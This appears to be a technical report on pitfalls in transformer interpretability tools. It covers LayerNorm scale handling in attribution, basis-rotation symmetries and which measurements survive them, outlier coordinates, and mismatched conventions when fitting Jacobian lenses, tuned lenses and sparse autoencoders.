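TransformerLens's attribution function, `logit_attrs`, subtracts the mean for LayerNorm models and divides by the frozen scale, but it doesn't multiply by γ, so its results are correct only if γ is already in $W_U$. According to a comment in the source code, such helper functions depend on the internal structure of the old loader.

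### How far attribution is from removal

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each attention head's frozen-scale attribution with the true direct effect of removing it in GPT-2 Small. They measured both on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. To get the true direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector and recomputed the norm. Later layers don't react to the removal in this test, so it isolates the final norm. On average, the two numbers differed by 49.07% of the size of the direct effect (95% interval 29.92% to 66.10%).

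This is a surprisingly large difference, given that a single head usually makes up a small part of the residual stream. The algebra suggests a reason. If σ is the scale of the full vector, σ′ is the scale after removing the component, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of the logit that comes from everything else, then

$$\text{direct effect}-\text{attribution}=\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\right)z_{\text{rest}}.$$

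If the rest of the logit is 100 and removing a head increases the scale by 1%, the difference is about 1, which could be more than the head's own contribution. For the gap between two tokens' logits, if the rest of the gap is 4, the difference is only 0.04. Baroni and colleagues' figure is for single tokens, so some of the 49% may come from a shift shared by all tokens, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Attributions for the gap between two tokens are probably closer to the true effect.

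Baroni and colleagues also tested models without LayerNorm. They replaced each norm's standard deviation with a fixed average, one norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements so that it could adapt. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. In the modified GPT-2 Small, attribution and direct effect were identical, as they must be when the scale is constant. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning that kept its norms had an error of 57.85%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result.

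On a filtered version of the Pile, the modified models predict text almost as well as the originals, with loss per token rising by 0.086 for GPT-2 Small and 0.025 for GPT-2 XL. The modified models are overconfident in general, and on the unfiltered Pile the modified XL was so overconfident on a few sequences that its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

The models without LayerNorm also have different weights from the originals. Baroni and colleagues suggest using them as stand-ins for the originals, but with caution, and a result found on one still needs checking on the original. The evidence is also limited to GPT-2. A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

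### What removing LayerNorm did not fix

Many researchers expected removing LayerNorm to help with attribution patching as well, because LayerNorm was one of the main suspected causes of that method's errors. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient, which takes much less compute but is less accurate.

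Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Removing LayerNorm made no real difference. Their measure of improvement, where a positive number would mean smaller errors, averaged −0.026 over the layers (standard deviation 0.082). They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts.

The modified models also reveal the effect of GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which frozen-scale attribution misses. These neurons are in the last MLP and write large vectors that affect all the logits about equally. They work mainly through the final norm. A longer residual vector increases the denominator, which shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the prediction less confident. Frozen-scale attribution holds the denominator constant, so it shows these neurons having almost no effect on the logit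 gap between any two tokens.

Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. A study of a model's confidence should therefore recompute the scale after removing a component, even if it uses frozen-scale attribution to study which token the model ranks highest.

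### Very long vectors at the first position

The choice of scale matters most at the start of a prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, and reaches nearly ten times that of the vectors at other positions. It falls back towards its original length in the last layers.

Recomputing the scale at each position removes this difference in length. Freezing the scale at its final value leaves the difference in, because the lens then divides a very long vector from the middle of the model by a normal-sized number. If h were seven times x instead of half of it, recomputing the scale would still give B a probability of 0.576, but freezing it would give 0.993. A heatmap made with a frozen scale could therefore show the model as almost certain at the first position through most of the middle layers.

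Sharing one scale across the prompt, as in the Llama 3.2 code above, causes the opposite problem. Suppose a prompt has one vector of length 3,600 and nine of length 400. The root mean square of these lengths is 1,200, so the nine ordinary tokens get a third of their proper logits. The long vector also accounts for 90% of the total squared length, so it can dominate any average based on squared lengths or squared errors.

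Baroni and colleagues found that the long vector disappears when they remove LayerNorm, and the length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500. The attention the first token receives changes much less. The share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

The simplest policy is to leave the first position out of any average over tokens and to say so. GPT-2's end-of-text tokens also tend to have unusually large scales wherever they appear, and Baroni and colleagues excluded both these tokens and the first position when setting a target scale for their fine-tuning. The unusual vector at the first position belongs to the start token if the software adds one, and otherwise to the first word of the prompt, whose readout can then look very different.

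## Decide which claims depend on the choice of basis

The quarter-turn example near the start used a toy model with no normalisation. Real models normalise the residual stream before every layer, and the kind of norm determines which rotations leave the output unchanged. A measurement that changes under such a rotation depends on the basis in which a checkpoint stores its weights, so it can't be a property of the function the model computes.

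### Rotating an RMSNorm model

Suppose an RMSNorm model has its γ folded into the weights, so each norm only divides a vector by its root mean square, r. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix ($Q^\top Q = I$), which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. We can rotate the model by multiplying everything that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding, by Q and replacing each matrix W that reads from the stream with $WQ^\top$.

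The stream then starts as Qh instead of h. Since Q doesn't change lengths, r(Qh) = r(h), and a layer that reads the stream computes

$$WQ^\top\frac{Qh}{r(Qh)}=W\,\frac{Q^\top Q\,h}{r(h)}=W\,\frac{h}{r(h)}.$$

This is what it computed before. The layer's output is now multiplied by Q, so the next residual vector is again Q times the original. The same argument works for every layer up to the unembedding, and the logits don't change.

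For example, the vector (10, 0) seems to have an outlier in its first coordinate. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (7.07, 7.07), which has no outlier but still has length 10. The same rotation turns the unembedding rows (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no" into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the model applies RMSNorm without a learned scale before unembedding, the logits are 1.41 and 0 in both versions.

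The proof only works if γ is folded into the weights, because γ multiplies each coordinate separately. If γ = (1, 3) stays in the norm, the norm maps (10, 0) to (1.41, 0). It maps the rotated vector to (1, 3), which is (2.83, 1.41) after rotating back, so the next layer would get a different input.

Two compression methods rely on this symmetry. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved the symmetry and used it to rotate activations onto their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Deleting the directions with the least variation removed up to 25% of Llama 2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used a random rotation to spread outliers over many coordinates, because these large values make activations hard to store in 4 bits. Converting Llama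 2 70B to 4 bits this way worsened its perplexity on a standard test by at most 0.47 points.

A model compressed with QuaRot has as many residual dimensions as the original, so a direction saved from the original will load without an error but point the wrong way.

### What LayerNorm and γ rule out

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes a vector's component along the all-ones direction. It turns (10, 0) into (1, −1), but if the vector is first rotated to (7.07, 7.07), LayerNorm turns it into zeros and the information is lost. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that rotations are safe if they leave the all-ones vector unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, this still allows rotations within 767 of the 768 dimensions.

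SliceGPT avoids the restriction by centring the writing weights first, which makes LayerNorm equivalent to RMSNorm. The rotated model must then use RMSNorm, because LayerNorm would still subtract the all-ones component, which may now contain information.

Keeping γ separate allows far fewer changes of basis. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that an RMSNorm model allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, while a LayerNorm model allows only reordering them and flipping all the signs together. Both results assume that no two coordinates have the same γ in every norm, which held in all five checkpoints examined. In tests on seven models, permitted changes moved the logits by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by about 106.

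Even these small changes can invalidate a list of coordinates. When Sweeney relabelled four models and recomputed the ten coordinates with the highest attribution, none of the original ten appeared until Sweeney mapped the labels back.

### Freedom inside attention heads

Queries and keys have their own coordinates, separate from the residual stream's. Without rotary embeddings, any invertible matrix can transform the keys without changing the attention scores, if its inverse compensates in the queries. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) finds that rotary embeddings restrict these transformations to a rotation and a rescaling of each pair of coordinates that the embedding rotates together.

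Sharing keys between heads reduces the freedom further. The formulas in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) give 524,288 free parameters for a basic transformer layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, and 1,024 for a layer of the same size with rotary embeddings and eight shared sets of keys.

The remaining freedom can still change a result. Suppose two keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), where the first two coordinates form one rotary pair and the last two form another. Their cosine similarity is 0. If we triple the first pair in every key and divide it by three in every query, no attention score changes, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.8.

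Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding cached keys that are similar to each other. Two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues argue that the cosine similarities between keys can't explain the model's computation, though they don't dispute that KeyDiff works. The same kind of rescaling changes the size of the gradients for a head's query and key weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this can also change a ranking of heads by gradient.

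Rotary embeddings don't affect values and outputs, so these allow more changes of basis than queries and keys do. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the values to make a model easier to compress, but leaves the queries and keys alone because they allow too few rotations to help.

An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons would change the computation. Reordering neurons, and sometimes rescaling them, preserves the computation, but a claim about one MLP neuron still depends less on the choice of basis than a claim about one residual coordinate.

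### Which measurements survive

Folded models also allow uniform scaling of the residual stream. Doubling the embedding and every layer's output doubles the whole stream, and the next norm cancels the change. The absolute length of a residual vector therefore does not affect the output, but its length relative to other vectors in the stream does.

The table assumes that γ has been folded into the weights and that the norm permits the rotation. The centring column applies to LayerNorm models. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is 3 for a normal distribution and about 1,000 for a vector with one non-zero coordinate in 1,000.

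| Measurement | Rotating the stream | Scaling the whole stream | Centring writing weights | Changing coordinates inside a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and attention patterns | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Logit lens rankings | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Length of a residual vector | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Cosine between two residual vectors | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
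| Singular values of $W_OW_V$ | Same | All change by one factor | Change | Same |
| Value of one residual coordinate | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Kurtosis across a vector's coordinates | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of coordinates below a fixed size | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Lengths of keys and cosines between them | Same | Same | Same | Change |

"Sparsity" can refer to the coordinates of a residual vector or to the feature activations of a sparse autoencoder. Rotating a residual vector whose coordinates are mostly zero usually removes the zeros, but rotating the model and its autoencoder together leaves the feature activations exactly as sparse.

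Claims that fail after a rotation can often be rewritten to hold. For example, "coordinate 1 is unusually large" can become "activations vary unusually widely along this direction", which still holds if the direction is rotated too. Publishing the direction as a vector, with the model's revision, lets others find it in a rotated copy of the model.

### Trained models do have special axes

Trained models don't spread their information evenly over the coordinates, though we might expect them to if rotations don't matter. Tim Dettmers found that certain residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

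In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in a large test batch. The kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation.

The first experiment tested LayerNorm by training a model with an RMSNorm that had one learned scale instead of one per coordinate. The model still developed outliers, if anything more extreme ones. The second experiment tested rounding by randomly rotating the weights of a trained model. The loss, about 3.02 nats per token, barely changed, so the finished model didn't need its special axes.

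They then trained two models with fixed rotations built in. One applied the same rotation whenever a layer read from the residual stream and reversed it whenever a layer wrote. This model had outliers in the coordinates its layers computed in, but not in the residual stream. The other used a different rotation for every read and write, and its outliers almost disappeared. Both learned about as well as the original. Outliers seem to develop mainly when many layers share the same coordinates, and models don't seem to need them to learn.

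Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, this leaves roughly the sign of each coordinate, so for a gradient of (4, 1), Adam moves in the direction (1, 1). If we train in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54) and Adam again moves along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent moves along (4, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

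The forum post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* follows up this suspicion and reaches the conclusion in its title. Caples, a co-author, explains that ordinary gradient descent doesn't work against features lining up with the coordinates, but there are so many possible directions that they are very unlikely to do so by chance. Caples guesses that axes formed under Adam would persist if training later switched to gradient descent.

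Adam may not be the only cause of outlier coordinates. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* suggests that Adam may be interacting with the layer norms. The RMSNorm experiment doesn't rule this out, because that model still normalised its activations. More recent comparisons have found heavier-tailed activations in transformers with residual connections than in those without. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proposes optimisers whose updates rotate along with the weights. If these replace Adam, outlier coordinates may become less common.

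Training can therefore make an axis special even when the model could compute the same function in a different basis. *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers* singles out dimension 275 in one model, which can be a valid finding about that checkpoint. In a rotated copy of the model, however, removing coordinate 275 would be a different experiment, and the equivalent experiment would remove a mixture of many coordinates.

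Claims about individual coordinates can carry over to fine-tuned versions of a model. Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their positions in models descended from the same base. Between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a match that was stable across sets of prompts.

### What changes between layers

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds to the same vector, so coordinate 5 is the same axis throughout, even though people often describe the middle layers as using a different basis from the last one. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* explains that giving each layer its own rotation requires adding a rotation to the skip connections, which carry the vector past each layer. SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block, so coordinate 5 in its models can mean something different after every block.

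In an ordinary model, layers can differ in how they use the directions. Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", and the vector in a middle layer is (0, 3). A later block reads this vector and adds (3, −3), so the final vector is (3, 0). The model answers "yes", but a logit lens on the middle layer gives "no". Rotating the whole model wouldn't correct this, because the lens gives the same ranking after any permitted rotation.

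Many of GPT-2's layers seem to write in directions the unembedding already reads, and GPT-Neo's layers seem to do so less. This helps explain why the logit lens worked well on GPT-2 and badly on GPT-Neo.

A constant offset would have a similar effect. If every middle-layer vector contained an extra (0, 5) that a late block removed, the lens would be biased towards "no" at every position. That fits the systematic bias Belrose and colleagues measured on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and a tuned lens can correct this kind of error with its added vector. None of this explains why training produced such different results in two similar architectures.

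A logit-lens plot in which the answer first appears at layer 20 is therefore ambiguous. The model may have computed the answer at that layer, or it may have computed it earlier and moved it at layer 20 into the directions the unembedding reads. A tuned lens that finds the answer at layer 12 would support the second explanation.

Yao and colleagues object to reusing a direction from one layer at another just because the vectors have the same number of dimensions. In an ordinary transformer, the cosine between directions from different layers is at least well defined, because a rotation of the basis applies to both and leaves the cosine unchanged. But a high cosine doesn't show that later layers respond to the direction in the same way. That needs a separate test at each layer.

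### Which features of the growth curves survive

Residual vectors also tend to get longer as they pass through a model. The best-known measurements are informal ones from 2023. In GPT-2 XL, excluding the first position, the average length grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, almost fivefold in total. Several other models showed similar growth over part of their depth, although the length fell across some layers in some of EleutherAI's models.

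These measurements used TransformerLens with its default settings, so they describe centred vectors. Rotating the stream or scaling it uniformly leaves the 4.5% growth per layer unchanged, but restoring the mean might change it. If the centred length grew from 100 to 488 and the mean added a constant component of length 200 at right angles to it, the raw length would grow from 224 to 527, or only about 2.4% per layer.

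For a LayerNorm model, the centred curve is more useful because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before the layers receive their input. RMSNorm keeps the mean, so the curve for an RMSNorm model should include it. A plot comparing the two kinds of model should be labelled with the length used for each.

The explanation for the growth depends more on how the weights were processed than the growth curves do. The original analysis found that the size of $W_OW_V$ grew at about the same rate as the attention layers' output, which suggested that the model had learned larger weights in later layers. It also argued that these larger weights must be useful, because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages them. But folding had already multiplied γ into those matrices, and training code often exempts γ from weight decay. If γ was responsible for the growth, the raw matrices could be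 about the same size in every layer, and weight decay might not have penalised the growth.

Growth also affects experiments that add a direction to the stream to change a model's behaviour. A vector of length 50 is half the stream's length when that length is 100, but about a tenth when it is 488. Yao and colleagues note that one popular method scales its vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, and another doesn't rescale them at all. Reporting the added vector's length as a fraction of the stream's length at that layer makes such experiments easier to compare.

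### Whether an explanation can be unique

A rotation gives one mechanism many descriptions, but they are easy to reconcile because Q converts each exactly into the others. A more serious dispute is whether a model's behaviour has only one correct explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that a behaviour can have more than one. A circuit, meaning a set of components that produces a behaviour, can fit several algorithms, and an algorithm can fit several circuits.

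Sun and Toneva respond by testing whether two models share an explanation, which is easier than identifying the explanation. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether they can tell from the internal representations which model a variant came from. If they can't, they treat the models as equivalent. The comparison allows for linear changes of basis, so a rotation can't affect the result.

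Among small transformers built to recognise whether a list was a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, those that sorted the list had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but 0.01 with those that counted duplicates. On a task about identifying who receives an object, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits.

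The weak point is that someone has to find the circuit first. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it preserves the model's output when they replace everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

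The replacement values matter too. In tests with edited circuits on a task about comparing years, the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from another prompt, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Setting a head's output to zero can also make results harder to reproduce, because folding value biases changes what is removed. Replacing the output with its value from another prompt avoids this, because the bias contributes the same constant in both runs.

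Interpretations can also be unstable within one checkpoint. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder before and after. In the worst layer, the overlap was equivalent to about 8 of the 20 features. Some of this change probably reflected a real change in the model's behaviour, because its next-token prediction also changed for 21% of these edits.

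Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the model we have. But they argue that a claim that ignores the alternative versions for this reason applies only to those weights. To make a more general claim about a geometry that these symmetries can change, a researcher needs to show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs, which few papers do.

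## Match a fitted lens or sparse autoencoder to the right activations

A shared lens or sparse autoencoder is a set of matrices that can multiply any vector of the right length. If the vector comes from the wrong layer, or from a model whose weights a library has rewritten, the code still returns a list of words or features, and the list often looks reasonable.

The fit only tells us how the tool behaves on activations produced in the same way as those used for fitting. Besides the checkpoint, that means matching:

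- the layer numbering, and whether the activation enters or leaves the block
- the target layer, if the tool is a Jacobian lens
- the token positions that went into the fit, and whether the prompts began with a start token
- the rule for averaging over positions and prompts
- any scaling of the activations before they reach the tool
- the processing of the model's weights.

The layer number is the easiest detail to get wrong. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, a set of fitting scripts for the 36-block model Qwen3-4B, numbers the blocks 0 to 35 and stores one matrix for each block's output, with none for the embedding. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embedding, so the matrix for layer 6 belongs with entry 7 of that list, counting from 0. Token positions are also easy to confuse, because the activation at position t predicts the token at t + 1. The scripts' viewer prints both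 tokens to prevent this mistake.

### Four errors without a symptom

The best record of such mistakes is *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the model card that is the source of the noise floor and drift figures near the start of this report. Its author got the conventions wrong four times, and every wrong version produced plausible numbers. The author found the errors only by comparing the code's output with a published lens for another model, Qwen3.5-4B.

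In the original paper's reference code, "layer ℓ" means the residual stream leaving block ℓ. Reading the stream as it enters the block gives the Jacobian for layer ℓ−1 instead. That Jacobian had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens, so the mismatch could be mistaken for noise from a small sample.

The identity matrix that all Jacobian lenses share may also make the match look better than it is. Suppose the comparison uses a direction v of length 1, and each lens adds a vector of length a at right angles to v. If the two added vectors have a cosine similarity of c, the overall similarity is

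$$\frac{1+a^2c}{1+a^2}.$$

An overall similarity of 0.96 means the learned parts have a similarity of 0.92 if a = 1, but have nothing in common if a = 0.2. It isn't clear from the card whether the 0.96 was calculated before or after subtracting v.

The published lens differentiates the output of the second-to-last block, but the author had assumed it used the last. In Olmo 3 7B, which has 32 blocks numbered from 0, the target layer is therefore layer 30.

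The published fit leaves out the first four source positions and the last one. The last position has no later positions to influence, so its Jacobian is close to the identity. In a 128-token text, it would be one of 124 positions, so including it would change the average by less than 1%.

The published fit averages over the positions in each prompt and then over prompts. Pooling all the positions would give longer prompts more weight. If one prompt has 10 positions with a mean of 1 and another has 100 with a mean of 2, averaging by prompt gives 1.5 and pooling gives 1.91.

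With all four errors corrected, the code matched the published lens at 0.9984 on 12 concept words, and the lengths agreed to within 0.2%. The author also compared the shortcut for computing derivatives with a brute-force calculation, and the two agreed to within 0.0000006. That check is worth doing, but it can't catch errors like these four, because a program can accurately compute the derivative for the wrong layer.

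An even stricter test is to run the new code and the reference code on the same model. *Silent Dissent* refitted its Gemma lens using 100 WikiText sequences, tested the code for it this way, and found agreement to 0.00000001.

### Public lenses follow different recipes

The Olmo card's conventions apply to only one family of Jacobian lenses, though the card presents them as the way a Jacobian lens works. That family, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers eight models and describes its recipe as faithful to the original paper. Other lenses based on the same paper, such as *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, use different conventions.

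| Lens | Target | Initial positions skipped | Text used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second-to-last block | Apparently none | 1,000 sequences of pretraining-like text |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | Second-to-last block | 4 | 25 prompts from the Pile |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | Last block | 16 | 1,000 prompts from FineWeb |
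| *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Pythia and Mamba | Last block | 16 | 1,000 prompts from WikiText-103 |

The original paper contributes to the confusion by giving the second-to-last layer as the default for Sonnet 4.5 in its text, but the final layer as the default in a pseudocode comment. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last block sometimes adds noise to the word lists, perhaps because that block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. They compared five recipes and got fairly consistent results, though the second-to-last layer was slightly better for finding unspoken intermediate concepts.

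Either target can be a sensible choice, but a lens with one target doesn't numerically replicate a lens with the other. When the file includes a matrix for the target itself, as the eight-model collection does, that matrix is exactly the identity, so you can quickly identify an unfamiliar lens's target by looking for the identity matrix.

Masks also differ in what they cover. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* excludes the first 16 positions as both sources and targets, though the model still processes those tokens. In a 128-token text, this leaves 111 source positions, whereas skipping only the first four leaves 123.

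Two lenses can also differ in how their gradients are computed. The eight-model collection includes a second kind of lens, the R-lens, which treats some quantities, such as the denominator of each RMSNorm, as constants when computing gradients. Both kinds have the same forward pass, target, number of prompts and filename (`lens.pt`), so you can distinguish them only by the folder name and the notes inside the file.

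### When the target is out of reach

In some architectures, a lens fitted to the wrong target can miss meaningful content in the activations. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which sends its activations through the same 48 layers four times. They first fitted the lens to the final output, as one would for an ordinary transformer, and it showed only punctuation throughout the first three passes. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each pass, meaningful words appeared from the second pass onwards.

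"Layer 20" is ambiguous in a model that runs layer 20 four times. A standard recording hook silently keeps only the activation from the last pass. Wang and Reid numbered each run of each layer separately, 192 in all, and attached hooks that respond only to their assigned run.

Their results also show that poor agreement with the model's final prediction is weak evidence of a mismatched lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, they tested a map spanning 39 layers. The map's top word matched the model's only 2% of the time. But on a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, the same map still carried "Italy", a word that isn't in the prompt.

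### Sums, averages and the size of a lens vector

The Jacobian lens formula averages over pairs of source and target positions, where the target is at the same position as the source or later. According to *jacobian-lens*, the paper's reference code, the implementation sums the effects on all target positions and then averages over the sources.

For texts of the same length, the reference method and dividing by the number of position pairs give results that differ only by a constant factor. At the target layer, each position affects only itself, so the reference method gives the identity matrix. In a text with S positions, only S of the S(S + 1)/2 pairs contribute, so dividing by the number of pairs gives the identity times 2/(S + 1). *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, divides by the number of pairs and checks for exactly this factor.

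With 64 positions, the factor is 0.031. The final norm cancels it, so the word lists match. But if a researcher steered the model towards a word by adding an unscaled lens vector to the residual stream, the steering would be about 32 times as strong with the reference version.

Another plausible reading of the formula, averaging over each source position's targets first and then over sources, does change the word lists. If the first of 100 positions affects itself by 1 and each later position by 0.01, its effects sum to 1.99 and average about 0.02. The last position affects only itself, so its sum and average are both 1. Averaging therefore gives the last position about 50 times as much weight as the first. Because the last position's Jacobian is nearly the identity, the result is closer to the logit lens.

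A Jacobian lens averages derivatives of the final residual vector before the final norm, so code that differentiates all the way to the logits fits a different lens. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses Jacobian lenses to study AI agents, points out that the two averages differ because the norm's derivative depends on the context. A norm divides by the length of the residual vector, so averaging logit derivatives would give more weight to contexts with short final vectors.

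### The failed replication on GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues found that excluding the first several tokens gave no meaningful improvement on Sonnet 4.5. However, excluding initial positions made a large difference on GPT-2 in the informal replication that also measured the effect of the output bias.

The replication fitted Jacobian lenses to GPT-2 small on 30 sequences, then used 60 other prompts to measure the median rank each lens gave the model's own top token. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer. Fitting on 150 sequences didn't help. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens was better at 1 of 23 layers, by one rank.

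The replication then refitted the lens on GPT-2 small, skipping the first 0, 16 and 32 positions. The average of the early layers' median ranks fell from 8,320 to 1,937 to 408, but the lens still did worse in the comparison at every layer.

The first position probably explains the first part of that improvement. GPT-2 builds an extremely long vector there, so a small change at that position in an early layer can have a very large effect later on. Gurnee and colleagues mention that individual Jacobians are sometimes extreme enough for the choice of average to matter. If one of 123 positions has an effect of 100 and the rest have an effect of 1, the mean is 1.8. But skipping the first 16 positions already excludes the first one, so something else must explain the improvement from 1,937 to 408.

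The implementation was probably sound. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, and the derivatives matched the effects of small perturbations to the real network to within 0.000001. As in the Olmo case, these checks would not catch a wrong convention. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 medium that skipped 16 positions, the Jacobian lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens.

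But predicting the next token is a poor test of the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that it was the worst of their three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Their case for it is that it finds concepts the model uses but doesn't output, which the GPT-2 replication didn't test. It beat the other two lenses at finding these concepts on all six sets of prompts.

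It did include one test closer to the lens's purpose of showing what the model may say later. The test used layer 9 to predict the tokens one to five positions further ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, by about 8 to 9 nats. This result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one layer of a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well.

Tests on somewhat larger models suggest that which lens does better depends heavily on the measure. In *JLence*, the logit lens equalled or beat the Jacobian lens at predicting the next token in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 of the same model when the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. At 7 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens was also better at next-token prediction, matching the model's top token 10.7% of the time at layer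 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

The GPT-2 results are good evidence that the standard recipe predicts next tokens poorly on small models and that its details need retuning there. They provide little evidence about whether the lens finds unspoken concepts.

In one attempt to fix the lens, keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. That score was misleading, because only nine different tokens ever ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's outlier coordinates. Selecting individual entries by size also depends on the basis, so the same procedure on a rotated copy of GPT-2 would keep different information.

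### When a tool fitted on raw weights meets centred activations

Most shared lenses are fitted to activations from raw weights, but a script that uses the old TransformerLens defaults on a LayerNorm model produces centred activations. The effect of this mismatch depends on the tool. This argument is derived from the formulas alone, without measurements.

Suppose every block and the unembedding read the residual stream through a LayerNorm. Adding the same number c to every coordinate of h changes no block's output, so the addition travels along the stream and arrives unchanged in the final residual vector. It has no effect at other positions. With **1** for the vector of all ones and the reference code's scaling, the Jacobian must therefore satisfy

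$$J_\ell\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J_\ell(h-\mu\mathbf 1)=J_\ell h-\mu\mathbf 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, a Jacobian lens fitted on raw weights gives the same readout on raw and centred activations, because the final LayerNorm subtracts the mean and so removes the difference between them.

For example, let J have rows (2, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), each summing to 1. J maps the raw vector x = (4, 1, 1) to (7, 1, 4) and the centred vector (2, −1, −1) to (5, −1, 2). Subtracting the mean from either result gives (3, −3, 0).

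This only works if the readout includes the norm. Some experiments leave out the norm and score a concept by multiplying the activation by a single row of $W_UJ_\ell$. With the unembedding rows from the earlier example, the scores for A, B and C are 7, −1 and −4 on the raw vector, and 5, 1 and −2 on the centred one. The scores shift by different amounts because the rows of the raw $W_U$ don't all have the same mean.

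A tuned lens has no such protection. Nothing in its training forces the matrix A to leave **1** alone, even though it starts from the identity, which does. Suppose training doubles the second coordinate and leaves the others as they were, with no offset. The lens maps x to (4, 2, 1) and the centred x to (2, −2, −1). With γ = (1, 3, 1) as before, the logits are:

| Input to the tuned lens | A | B | C | Top token |
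|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw x, as in training | 1.34 | 0.80 | 1.07 | A |
| Centred x | 1.37 | 2.94 | 0.39 | B |

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. If a feature's encoder weights are (1, 1, 1) and its bias is −4, its activation is 2 on the raw x. On the centred x, the weighted sum plus the bias is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature appears to be off.

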